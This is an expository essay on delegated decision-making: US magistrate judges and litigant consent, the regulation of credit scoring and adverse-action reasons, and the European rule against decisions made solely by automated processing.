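The Federal Magistrates Act of 1968 replaced the United States commissioners, who had tried petty offences, with magistrates who could also try "minor offences", which carried at most a year in prison. According to the amendment notes in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a magistrate had to explain that the defendant could have a district judge and, where the right existed, a jury, and could hold the trial only if the defendant then signed a consent giving up both. Anyone the magistrate convicted could appeal to a district judge.

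In 1976 Congress expanded the magistrates' work before trial. Under Title 28 of the U.S. Code, magistrates decide lesser questions, and a district judge can reconsider a ruling that is clearly wrong or contrary to law. On motions that could end a case or keep evidence out of a criminal trial, magistrates write a recommendation. The parties have fourteen days to object (ten before 2009), and the district judge must make a "de novo determination" of any part a party objects to. Congress did not require the parties' consent for this, since the final decision still belonged to a tenured judge.

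Congress went further in 1979 and let magistrates conduct whole civil trials if all the parties consented. A Senate committee wrote that there should be "no pressure, tacit or expressed" on them to do so. Under the Act, the court's clerk, not a judge, told the parties about the option and collected their answers. The Act also forbade the district judge and the magistrate to persuade anyone to consent. A rule of procedure hid the answers from both judges unless everyone had agreed, so that a party who refused would not suffer for it later. The parties could also choose in advance to send any appeal to a district judge instead of the court of appeals, and Congress told the courts to keep those appeals inexpensive.

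The House committee expected consent to control quality as well, because it thought courts would use magistrates only where all participants felt the magistrates were competent. English merchants had similar control over arbitrators while the merchants could still dismiss them.

### Three rounds of amendment

In 1990 Congress replaced the ban on persuasion with a rule that lets the district judge or the magistrate judge remind the parties that a magistrate judge is available, provided the judge adds that they are free to refuse "without adverse substantive consequences". There were about 4,900 civil consent cases in 1987, according to a Senate report, and 4,958 in the year to June 1990. By 1995 there were 8,967. The timing suggests that the reminders led more parties to consent, although heavier caseloads may also have made a magistrate judge more attractive.

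In 1996 Congress abolished the optional appeal to a district judge. The parties lost the cheaper route, but they could still go to the court of appeals, whose judges also have life tenure.

The same 1996 Act let defendants consent to misdemeanour trials aloud in court instead of in writing. It also removed the need for consent in the least serious cases, such as minor motoring offences, and in 2000 Congress removed it for all petty offences. These carry up to six months in prison, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska's guide to magistrate judges' powers, so a magistrate judge can imprison someone for that long even if the person asked for a tenured judge. The 2000 Act also repealed a provision that had barred magistrates from imprisoning juveniles in such cases.

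Consent is still necessary for Class A misdemeanours, which carry between six months and a year in prison. Magistrate judges dealt with 4,070 defendants in that class in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts figures. People convicted of petty offences can still appeal to a district judge, but they already had that right, so Congress did not add it to replace consent. They are also very poorly organised as a group, which fits the claim that safeguards weaken where nobody is in a position to defend them.

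### A second decision without the witnesses

The courts soon limited what the 1976 provision required, although its wording suggests the strongest form of review. In United States v. Raddatz (1980), a man accused of unlawfully receiving a firearm wanted to keep his statements to federal agents out of his trial. A magistrate heard the witnesses and believed the agents. The district judge accepted the magistrate's recommendation without hearing any of the witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough, because Congress had deliberately written "determination" rather than "hearing".

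Justice Stewart, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, dissented in *United States v. Raddatz*. He thought a judge could hardly decide afresh who was telling the truth by reading a transcript. Justice Powell agreed with the majority about the statute but would have found the procedure unfair in this case.

The majority accepted that "serious questions" would arise if a judge rejected a magistrate's view of a witness without hearing that witness. This gives a busy district judge a reason to agree with the magistrate, because the judge can agree after reading the papers but may have to repeat the hearing to disagree safely.

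In Thomas v. Arn (1985), an Ohio prisoner challenging her conviction had not objected to a magistrate's recommendation against her. The Supreme Court held that the regional court of appeals could treat that failure as giving up the right to appeal. It also read the 1976 provision as not requiring any review of findings to which nobody objects. Someone who misses the deadline for objecting can therefore lose both the district judge's fresh review and the appeal, although appeals courts may make exceptions.

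### What consent can and cannot waive

The Court's main account of consent comes from an agency case, Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor (1986). A customer had complained to the Commission about his broker, and the broker counterclaimed for money the customer owed. The customer lost and then argued that only a court with tenured judges could decide the counterclaim.

Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that Article III gives each litigant a personal right to an independent judge, which Schor had waived by taking his dispute to the agency. She said it also protects the judiciary from a Congress that might move cases to bodies it can control. Litigants cannot waive that second protection, because it serves "institutional interests that the parties cannot be expected to protect". The majority found that the agency's narrow power over counterclaims did not threaten the courts.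 Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, replied that the two protections are one, so consent could never cure a breach. He also feared that many small transfers, each harmless alone, would together do harm.

Three years later, in Gomez v. United States, the Supreme Court held that magistrates could not select the jury for a felony trial over the defendant's objection. In Peretz v. United States (1991), the Court considered the same procedure when the defense had consented. The trial judge had asked whether the defendant, who was accused of importing heroin, minded a magistrate choosing the jury, and his lawyer answered, "I would love the opportunity." The defendant objected only after his conviction. Five justices ruled against him, and Justice Stevens wrote that consent removed the constitutional doubt that had led the Court to read the Act narrowly in Gomez.

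Justice Marshall's statutory argument in dissent is hard to answer. Gomez had rested on two facts that a defendant's consent does not change. The Act does not mention felony jury selection, and that selection is hard to review because a transcript records what jurors say but not their gestures or the atmosphere in the room. Marshall also pointed out that a misdemeanour defendant then had to consent in writing, whereas Peretz, facing a far more serious charge, had signed nothing. Justice Scalia largely agreed with him about the statute.

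The majority had some evidence that magistrates were doing well. It quoted an appeals court's view that the system had exceeded its founders' "highest expectations", along with figures showing that magistrates handled nearly half a million proceedings in 1987. But those figures measure how much work magistrates did, not how often they were right, so they are better evidence that the courts needed magistrates than that magistrates had earned looser rules.

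In Gonzalez v. United States (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court added that a lawyer's consent to jury selection by a magistrate judge is enough, even if nobody asks the defendant. Only Justice Thomas dissented.

### Consent by saying nothing

Jon Withrow, a Texas prisoner, sued three members of the prison's medical staff for ignoring his medical needs. He and one defendant agreed to have a magistrate judge decide the case. The other two defendants, Joseph Roell and Petra Garibay, never said whether they agreed. On at least three occasions, their lawyer stayed silent when the magistrate judge stated that everyone had consented. The jury found for the defendants, and Withrow appealed. The court of appeals noticed that the two defendants' consent forms were missing and held that the magistrate judge never had the power to decide the case.

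In Roell v. Withrow (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice Souter held that courts can infer consent from conduct if a party knew of the right to refuse and went to trial before the magistrate judge anyway. Otherwise a litigant could keep quiet, wait for the verdict, and reveal the missing form only after losing. Souter also relied on differences in the Act's wording. The Act requires a "specific written request" for some part-time magistrate judges, and defendants in misdemeanour cases must consent "expressly", but for civil trials before full-time magistrate judges it requires only "consent".

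Justice Thomas, writing for the dissenters, argued that the Act requires parties to communicate their decision to the clerk, which they can hardly do by appearing in court. He objected to Souter's remark that the ruling left the right to a tenured judge "substantially honored", since in his view a court either protects the right or does not. He noted that the Texas attorney general's office represented the silent defendants, while Withrow had no lawyer at the trial.

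Souter's worry about tactical silence is a good reason to stop a party from objecting after a verdict, but a weaker one for calling silence consent, because a court could bar late objections without pretending that anyone had agreed. The practical result in Roell would have been much the same, but the requirement of express consent would still have applied for parties who objected in time.

The Court applied similar reasoning to bankruptcy judges, whom the courts of appeals appoint for fourteen years. Under an earlier ruling, they could not give final judgment on certain claims that would exist even without a bankruptcy. In *Wellness International Network v. Sharif*, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case, six justices held in May 2015 that bankruptcy judges could do so if the parties knowingly and voluntarily consented. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Wellness International Network,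 Ltd. v. Sharif* (2015) notes that this consent need not be express either. Justice Alito, one of the six, would have left that question open.

Sather (2015) quotes the majority's warning that without untenured judges the federal courts' work "would grind nearly to a halt". Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that the Constitution gives the judicial power to the courts, so private litigants cannot give it away, however useful that would be. By 2015 the courts depended so heavily on untenured judges that enforcing a strict limit would have been very disruptive. This supports the claim that acceptance weakens safeguards, though by a slightly different mechanism from familiarity. The longer the delegation lasts, the harder it becomes to insist on the original terms.

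### Tenured judges still supervise

Defenders of the system reply that the courts have delegated work to people they control. Justice Blackmun made the argument in Raddatz, and the Peretz majority adopted it. District judges appoint magistrates, can remove them for cause, and choose which matters to send them. If a magistrate gives in to outside pressure, a tenured judge is "waiting in the wings" to correct the error. Congress has also barred most cuts to full-time magistrates' salaries. Since neither Congress nor the president decides who keeps the job, a magistrate judge has little reason to please them.

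This is a strong answer to the fear that politicians will control the courts, but a less complete one for cases that magistrate judges decide by consent. Blackmun was describing recommendations, which a district judge can reject. In a consent case, no district judge reviews the judgment, though the district court can take the case back for good cause and the loser can appeal to the court of appeals, whose judges have tenure. The litigants are also protected by their right to refuse consent at the outset.

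Many parties evidently do not consent. The table takes its figures on consent cases from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Consent Cases Terminated by U.S. Magistrate Judges* and the total number of civil cases from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Civil Cases and Criminal Defendants Terminated*.

| Year | Consent cases that ended | Share of all civil cases that ended | Consent cases that went to trial |
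|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4,958 | 2.3% | 1,008 |
| 1995 | 8,967 | 3.9% | 1,596 |
| 2005 | 12,282 | 4.5% | 613 |
| 2015 | 16,378 | 6.0% | 375 |
| 2020 | 16,581 | 6.1% | 166 |
| 2025 | 17,364 | 4.3% | 175 |

The share of consent cases fell after 2020 because the courts closed about 50 percent more civil cases in 2025 than in 2020, while the number of consent cases rose only slightly. Many of the other cases settled or failed before the parties had much reason to choose a judge, so the share understates how often parties consent when the choice matters. One in five consent cases reached trial in 1990, compared with one in a hundred in 2025. Congress debated consent in 1979 mainly as a way to get a trial, but parties who consent today are mostly choosing who will rule on their motions.

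Local practice varies enormously. U.S. Courts' 2025 figures by district show 1,825 consent cases in Northern California and three in Kansas.

### Encouragement in Colorado, presumption in Oregon

In Colorado, the parties' consent rate was about 14% in 2024, half the rate of a decade earlier, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge opens new front in effort to increase magistrate judge handling* (2026). Nobody there knows why, and at an event in early 2025 two judges asked lawyers for anonymous explanations. The Gazette's *2 federal judges pitch lawyers on benefits of handing cases over to* (2025) reports that one explanation was the number of new magistrate judges and another was a perception that untenured judges are "less than" tenured ones.

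In December 2025 one of those two judges, Kato Crews, a former magistrate judge, began posting notices that encourage parties to consent. In them he mentions the advantage of having one judge throughout and the chance of an earlier trial, and he tells parties that refusing will do no harm. The 1979 Act would almost certainly have forbidden such notices. Crews's colleague John Kane has opposed the growth of magistrates' powers since at least 2011, for much the same reason as Roberts. People may consent to use the stairs, Kane wrote, but "One cannot 'consent' to the building's architecture".

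The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon has gone further by presuming that the parties consent when it assigns a new civil case to a full-time magistrate judge, according to its website in July 2026. The court later sends a notice with a deadline for declining, and a party who misses it can no longer decline. Social security cases follow a different procedure. In Roell, Souter had reassured the dissenters that implied consent would be "the exception, not the rule", because courts would still have to follow the ordinary procedure, in which parties who consent file a form saying so.

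Refusing consent can also delay a case in Oregon. The magistrate judge stays on the case and writes recommendations on the important motions, and if someone objects, review by a district judge generally takes another 60 days. Still, litigants there have protections that most people who sign a standard-form arbitration clause lack. The court asks for their consent after the dispute has begun, tells them they may refuse, and does not reveal their answers to any judge.

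## Credit scoring in the United States

Credit scoring replaced bank loan officers, who interviewed applicants, telephoned their references and judged their character. Arbitrators, agencies and magistrate judges, by contrast, took over decisions that had belonged to courts or to Congress. No law required a bank to leave lending decisions to a human, so lenders could adopt formulas without permission. Congress set conditions on scoring in the 1970s, when it was already in use.

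### A scorecard with three attributes

The economist David Durand showed in 1941 that records of past borrowers could help to separate good risks from bad ones. In 1956 William Fair and Earl Isaac founded the company now called FICO, which soon began selling scorecards to lenders. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several attributes, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. In this invented example, an applicant needs 100 points:

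| Attribute | Points available | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | Under 2 years: 10; 2 to 6 years: 20; over 6 years: 35 | 1 year | 10 |
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 60; one: 35; two or more: 10 | One | 35 |
| Share of credit card limits in use | Under 30%: 50; 30–70%: 30; over 70%: 10 | 50% | 30 |

The total is 75, so the lender refuses the loan.

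Statisticians set the points by comparing past customers who repaid with those who did not. They often scale the scores so that a fixed number of additional points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that number is 20, and that among borrowers with 100 points, 20 repay for each one who defaults. At 75 points the odds are 20 ÷ 2^(25/20), or about 8 to 1. A lender that earns $200 on a good loan and loses $4,000 on a bad one breaks even at 20 to 1, so it would set the cut-off at 100.

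A clerk could apply such a table in minutes, and a manager could tighten or loosen lending across every branch by changing one number. At first, lenders built scorecards from their own customers' records. In 1989 FICO introduced a general-purpose score based on the files of credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing records. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages, recommended its use in 1995. Loan officers increasingly dealt only with applications that the score left in doubt.

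### What Congress required

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulated the data in credit reports. Credit bureaus had to tell people what was in their files, investigate disputed entries and follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. A business that refused someone credit, insurance or a job because of a report had to identify the bureau that supplied it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, at a time when banks often refused to lend to a married woman without her husband's signature. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance, and gave refused applicants the right to be told the specific reasons. The Senate committee expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and that refused applicants would learn how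 to improve their chances or correct a mistake.

Neither Act gave applicants a right to a human decision or to a review on the merits. American law differs in this respect from the European rule that the EU's highest court applied to the German credit bureau SCHUFA in 2023.

### A test of statistical soundness with one use

Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote to implement the 1974 Act, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. The system must meet four requirements:

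- its data come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period;
- its purpose is to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests;
- its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it;
- the lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

The validation requirement applies only to credit scoring systems that award points for age, and even those may not count old age against an applicant. When a lender asked the trade website BankersOnline how to validate the scores it was buying, the site's *Validating a Credit Scoring System* (2001) answered that Regulation B imposed no duty to do so unless the system scored age. The regulation classes a formula that fails the test as "judgmental", even if nobody exercises any judgement in using it, but the formula is still lawful.

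Later rules filled part of this gap. In 2011 federal bank regulators issued guidance that banks should validate their models. FHFA (2019), the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, set standards for approving the credit scores they use, including accuracy and a record of predicting defaults. Both measures protect lenders and the financial system from bad predictions, but they only indirectly protect applicants from being wrongly refused.

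### How a lender picks its reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over Regulation B in 2011. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts several ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard and describes two. A lender can look for the attributes on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. With invented averages, the applicant above would get these results:

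| Attribute | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 10 | 15 | 5 | 29 | 19 |
| Late payments | 35 | 52 | 17 | 49 | 14 |
| Card limits in use | 30 | 36 | 6 | 41 | 11 |

The first method ranks late payments as the main reason, followed by card use. The second ranks time at address first, followed by late payments. A lender that gave two reasons could therefore lawfully list either pair in its letter to the same applicant.

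The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted. A notice can list "length of residence", for instance, without saying whether one year was too short. The lender also does not have to say what would be enough for approval. This applicant would pass with a clean payment record, but not by paying down the cards, which would add at most 20 points and bring the total to only 95.

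Lenders can leave applicants to request the reasons for a refusal, as long as they tell them that they have a right to ask. Some lenders treated the duty to give reasons as a formality long before machine learning. In Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (1983), an appeals court criticised a car-finance company for relying mechanically on a sample checklist and telling a refused applicant that his credit references were insufficient.

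### Reasons from a model that does not add up points

In a scorecard, each attribute contributes a fixed number of points to the total. In many newer models, the effect of one factor can depend on others. Suppose a model refuses only people who have both moved recently and missed a payment. Neither fact alone would lead to a refusal, so it isn't obvious which one caused it. Lenders use mathematical conventions to decide. A popular one, the Shapley value, averages each factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors, and here it would attribute the refusal equally to both.

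CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that after-the-fact methods of explaining a model only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for the least transparent models. Lenders could not use a model if they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding the model was no defence.

A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed vague reasons for credit decisions. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, it would probably have to identify the kind of shop or purchase, since "purchasing history" was too broad. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had brought a similar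 case in 2008, when it accused a card company of reducing limits partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with guidance on disputed credit reports, background checks and hiring scores, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) did not dispute the content of any of the 67 documents it covered. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) noted that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

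The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not the circulars, and the commentary still requires a lender to disclose the factors it actually scored. Withdrawing the circulars removed the worked examples and the instruction to CFPB staff to apply them. Lenders now have less reason to fear a federal challenge to a vague notice, though applicants can still sue.

Notices have therefore survived, and they help people whose files contain a mistake by showing them where to look. But they explain little about how the decision was made. This was already true with scorecards, and with a complex model the stated reason may itself be an estimate. Nobody seems to count how often a notice leads to a different decision. Mortgage lenders report their reasons for refusals to the government, but a May 2026 rule dropped reasons for refusal from the data the CFPB will collect on small-business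 loans.

### How often credit reports are wrong

The evidence on the right to correct a file is much better. In a study the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 people, chosen to resemble the general public, checked 2,968 of their own credit reports with a researcher's help. They disputed any errors that might affect their credit standing, and FICO helped work out how each correction changed their scores.

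| Result | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found a possible error that might matter | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, so might get a cheaper car loan | 52 | 5% |

About four in five participants who disputed something got a change, a far higher success rate than is usual for appeals against health insurers. But each participant had a trained helper, so the study shows what the right to dispute can do for people who use it well and provides little evidence of how many people use it.

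A 2013 handout among the papers of the Utah Legislature drew a more reassuring figure from the same data, that 97.8% of credit reports were materially accurate. That is a share of reports, and most people have three. The FTC's 5% is the share of people with a serious error in any of their reports, which matters more to a borrower who does not know which report a lender will use.

The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes interviews with 121 people whose disputes with a credit bureau had left at least one entry unchanged. Thirty-seven now accepted that the bureau was right. Of the 84 who still believed their report was wrong, half planned to give up, most often because the error seemed unimportant or because they lacked time. Forty-nine of the 121 said the bureau had never told them the result. Deleted information had reappeared in only two of the 202 corrected files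 that were checked a year later.

Congress has strengthened these rights several times. In 1996 it required the lenders and debt collectors that supply information to investigate disputes too. In 2003 it gave everyone a free annual credit report, and in 2010 it required businesses that refuse someone because of a credit score to disclose the score. Scoring became far more common over the same years, so these additions are evidence that acceptance does not always weaken safeguards.

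When a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau commonly reduces the dispute to a short code and sends it to the company that supplied the entry, which checks its own records. The CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, roughly 85% of them about credit or other consumer reports, but complaints are a poor measure of errors because credit-repair firms file many of them in bulk. The bureaus cited these bulk filings as a reason for not answering complaints individually, and in 2021 they reported granting relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints the CFPB examined, down from nearly 25% in 2019. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax, which was handling about 765,000 disputes a month, to pay $15 million over poor investigations. It also accused Experian in court that month of conducting sham investigations.

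The Supreme Court has also narrowed who can sue. TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Court held that the 6,332 people whose reports TransUnion had not sent to any business could not recover damages for the false label in federal court, because the label had not yet harmed them.

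### Insurance, renting and hiring

Credit data now affect decisions unrelated to borrowing. Most of the 1970 Act's protections cover these decisions too, because they apply to anyone who uses a credit report to refuse a person something. Insurers, landlords and employers must tell the person that a report played a part and let them dispute it, but do not have to give specific reasons for the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes that duty only on creditors.

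Car insurers began using credit-based scores widely in the 1990s. An FTC study in 2007 found that the scores predicted claims. Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average, but only a small part of the scores' predictive power came from acting as a proxy for race. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts nevertheless keep credit history out of car insurance prices, which suggests legislators there cared about more than accuracy.

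A landlord can reject a tenant on the basis of a score, with very little explanation. Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, had about 16 years of good rental history and a voucher that would pay much of her rent. In 2021 a landlord's agent refused her because the screening company SafeRent had scored her 324 and the building required 443. The agent told her that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She and others sued for discrimination. In a 2024 settlement, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score. Regulation B does not require such validation for most borrowers.

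Job applicants have the strongest protection. Since 1996, employers have had to get written permission before obtaining an applicant's credit report and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can then try to correct any mistakes while the job may still be open. Credit bureaus say they give employers a version of the report without a score, and about a dozen states further restrict employers' use of credit reports.

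### Did scoring make lending fairer?

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found discrimination in detailed files they collected on mortgage applications from 1990. Lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about eight percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances. A scoring formula that does not use an applicant's race cannot directly reproduce a loan officer's prejudice.

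Freddie Mac researchers had human underwriters and the company's automated system assess the same past loans to lower-income borrowers. In results published in 2002, the underwriters would have approved roughly half of the loans and the system more than four-fifths. The system also predicted defaults better. Freddie Mac was promoting the system, so the results call for some caution, but the test used loans whose outcomes were already known.

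Access to credit also widened. The share of American families with a bank credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 68% in 1998, and from 2% to 28% among the poorest fifth. Scoring let banks assess millions of strangers at low cost, although banks also gained the freedom to charge higher interest in those years. Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin found that after one car-finance company adopted scoring, it lent more to safer customers but demanded larger deposits from the riskiest, some of whom then bought no car.

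Credit scoring removed prejudice from the decision, but the data still reflected inequality. In 2007 the Federal Reserve examined about 300,000 credit files and ranked people's scores from 0 to 100. White people averaged 54 and Black people about 26. The scores predicted default within each group, and the Federal Reserve found no sign that they worked mainly as a substitute for race. If anything, Black borrowers later defaulted slightly more often than their scores implied. But a score can predict accurately even when the reasons a person has thin savings or missed payments are unfair. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that scores predict less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their files contain less information.

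The evidence on mortgage rates is also mixed. Robert Bartlett and colleagues reported in 2022 that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates than others who posed the same risk to the lender. Compared with traditional lenders, online lenders had smaller gaps on some government-insured loans but about the same gaps on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Scoring probably reduced discrimination in loan approvals, but the evidence does not show that it removed the need to check lenders.

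### The end of the effects test

Proving that a lender meant to discriminate is especially hard when a formula makes the decision. Regulation B therefore had another safeguard, the "effects test", also called disparate impact. If a neutral practice disadvantaged a protected group, the lender had to show a legitimate business need for it, and could still lose if a less harmful practice would have met that need just as well. The test gave lenders a reason to look for equally accurate models that refused fewer minority applicants.

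According to the National Consumer Law Center, the wording dated from 1977 and had hardly changed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact, and in November the CFPB proposed deleting it from Regulation B. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes the final rule of 22 April 2026, which removes the test and declares that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and stopped lenders from using race or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes.

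The CFPB based its argument on the Act's text, which forbids treating applicants differently "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The text lacks the words about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it accepted disparate impact in employment and housing law. Supporters of the change add that the disparate impact test pushes lenders to adjust their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Opponents reply that Congress knew of the employment cases when it expanded the Act in 1976, and that its committees said they wanted the same approach in lending.

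The CFPB did not base the change on a finding that credit models had become fair enough to need less supervision, so the change does not support the idea that decision-makers earn looser safeguards. The agency repealed the safeguard against unintended discrimination through its own rule, without a vote in Congress, and did not replace it.

Courts may still disagree with the CFPB, because after Loper Bright neither its old reading of the Act nor its new one binds them. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community development organisations sued over the rule on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second suit against it, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but that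 statute does not cover credit cards or car loans.

Other federal agencies are unlikely to fill the gap. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the FTC had also stopped enforcing disparate impact. Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them. Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, reports that the association's lawyers call the rules the most "expansive and aggressive" in the country.

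## The European rule against decisions by machine alone

American lenders could adopt scoring formulas without permission. The French parliament banned decisions of that kind in 1978, before many organisations were automating them. The ban inspired a Europe-wide rule in 1995, and the current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of information about people. European lawmakers therefore first refused the delegation and later accepted it through exceptions, most of which carried conditions.

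### The French ban of 1978

In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government planned to link its files on every citizen through a single identifying number, in a system called SAFARI. The scandal led to a data protection law. In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) traces article 2 of that law through its drafts. The government's 1976 bill barred only courts and public administration from assessing someone's behaviour on the sole basis of automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private organisations and made it stricter for courts by dropping the word "sole". A judge could then not rely on an automated profile of someone's personality at all, while a bank or a ministry could still use one alongside other grounds.

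The Senate's report on the bill mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States. The senators accepted that human decisions can be wrong too, but they worried more about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a decision required somebody to interpret the law. Proof that computers decide accurately would only partly address that concern, because it is about who is responsible for a decision. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind an automated result.

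The ban for courts has lasted. Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018) restated the difference between courts and everyone else when France revised the law that year. A ministerial answer of December 2019, reproduced in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), calls the ban the main guarantee against fully algorithmic justice. Judges have their own reasons to support the ban, which may help explain why it survived.

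### How the exceptions came in

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, counted less than a handful of countries with a rule like France's before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. The directive required every member state to have one. The European Commission's first draft, in 1990, resembled the French rule for ministries and companies and had no exceptions. The table compares the main versions.

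| Text | Whose decisions | What it restricted | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Courts, public bodies and private organisations | For courts, any reliance on an automated profile; for others, reliance on a profile alone | None |
| Commission draft, 1990 | Public bodies and private organisations | Assessing someone's conduct on the basis of an automated profile alone | None |
| Directive, article 15, 1995 | Anyone within the Directive's scope | Decisions with legal or significant effects that rest solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects, such as creditworthiness | Contracts; decisions authorised by law |
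| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | Anyone within the GDPR's scope | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing of any kind | Decisions necessary for a contract; decisions authorised by law; explicit consent |

The contract exception of 1995 applied if a company granted a person's request or took suitable measures to protect that person's interests. A bank that approved a loan automatically therefore owed the borrower no further safeguard. Bygrave points out that the borrower might be worse off without knowing it, because a program that ignored relevant details could offer a smaller loan on worse terms than the borrower deserved.

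The measures for people whose requests failed also became weaker during drafting. In the Commission's 1992 draft, these measures "must include" arrangements for the person to defend their point of view. In the final Directive, such arrangements were only an example of what a company might do.

The European Parliament proposed consent as an exception to the rule in 1992, but the Commission rejected the idea. Twenty years later the Commission proposed it itself, and the GDPR now accepts consent if it is explicit. This is a form of waiver, though it has more safeguards than an American arbitration clause, because consent must be freely given and people can withdraw it at any time. An employer who refuses to consider applicants unless they click "I agree" would have trouble showing that they agreed freely.

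In other ways the GDPR was stricter than the Directive. It covers automated decisions even if they do not evaluate anyone's personality, and an organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It also restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. During the negotiations the Parliament wanted to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and to require a human assessment with an explanation. The final text left out "or predominantly", so a decision made mostly by machine can still fall outside the rule.

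Lawmakers made the first exceptions to the ban when the Commission still described over-reliance on computers as something that "may become a major problem in future". They had no record of performance to judge, and the public could not yet have grown used to automated decisions, so neither proven reliability nor familiarity explains the exceptions well. Djeffal attributes the later changes partly to the Commission coming to see benefits in automation as well as risks. Replacing the ban with rights to object and be heard looks more like substituting one safeguard for another, but those rights help only people who use them.

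### What a human signature can do

The word "solely" leaves a large gap in the rule. A program might recommend a list of refusals that a bank employee then approves with a click. If that click counts as a human decision, the rule does not apply and the applicants lose every right that depends on it.

A very literal reading would make the rule useless in another way, because people write the programs and so no decision is entirely automatic. Bygrave proposed asking whether anyone had actively assessed the computer's result and exercised real influence on the outcome. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which Europe's data protection regulators adopted jointly, similarly required the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider the relevant data. According to Djeffal, some legal writers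 took the opposite view and stressed that the person who signs is accountable, however little that person contributed.

A 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice showed how easily a business could avoid the older rule. A woman wanted to know how SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, had calculated her score. The court held that a score was not an automated decision if it merely helped a person at the bank decide. It also let SCHUFA keep its formula secret.

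FIDIS, a European research network on identity and privacy, looked for court decisions on article 15 and found none. One reason was that there was less to challenge. Bygrave thought in 2000 that fully automated decisions were still far from widespread. The rule also offered people little protection. Member states could treat it as a right that people had to exercise, so an organisation could automate its decisions until somebody objected. Even if the objection succeeded, on Bygrave's reading, the organisation had to review its criteria but not change them.

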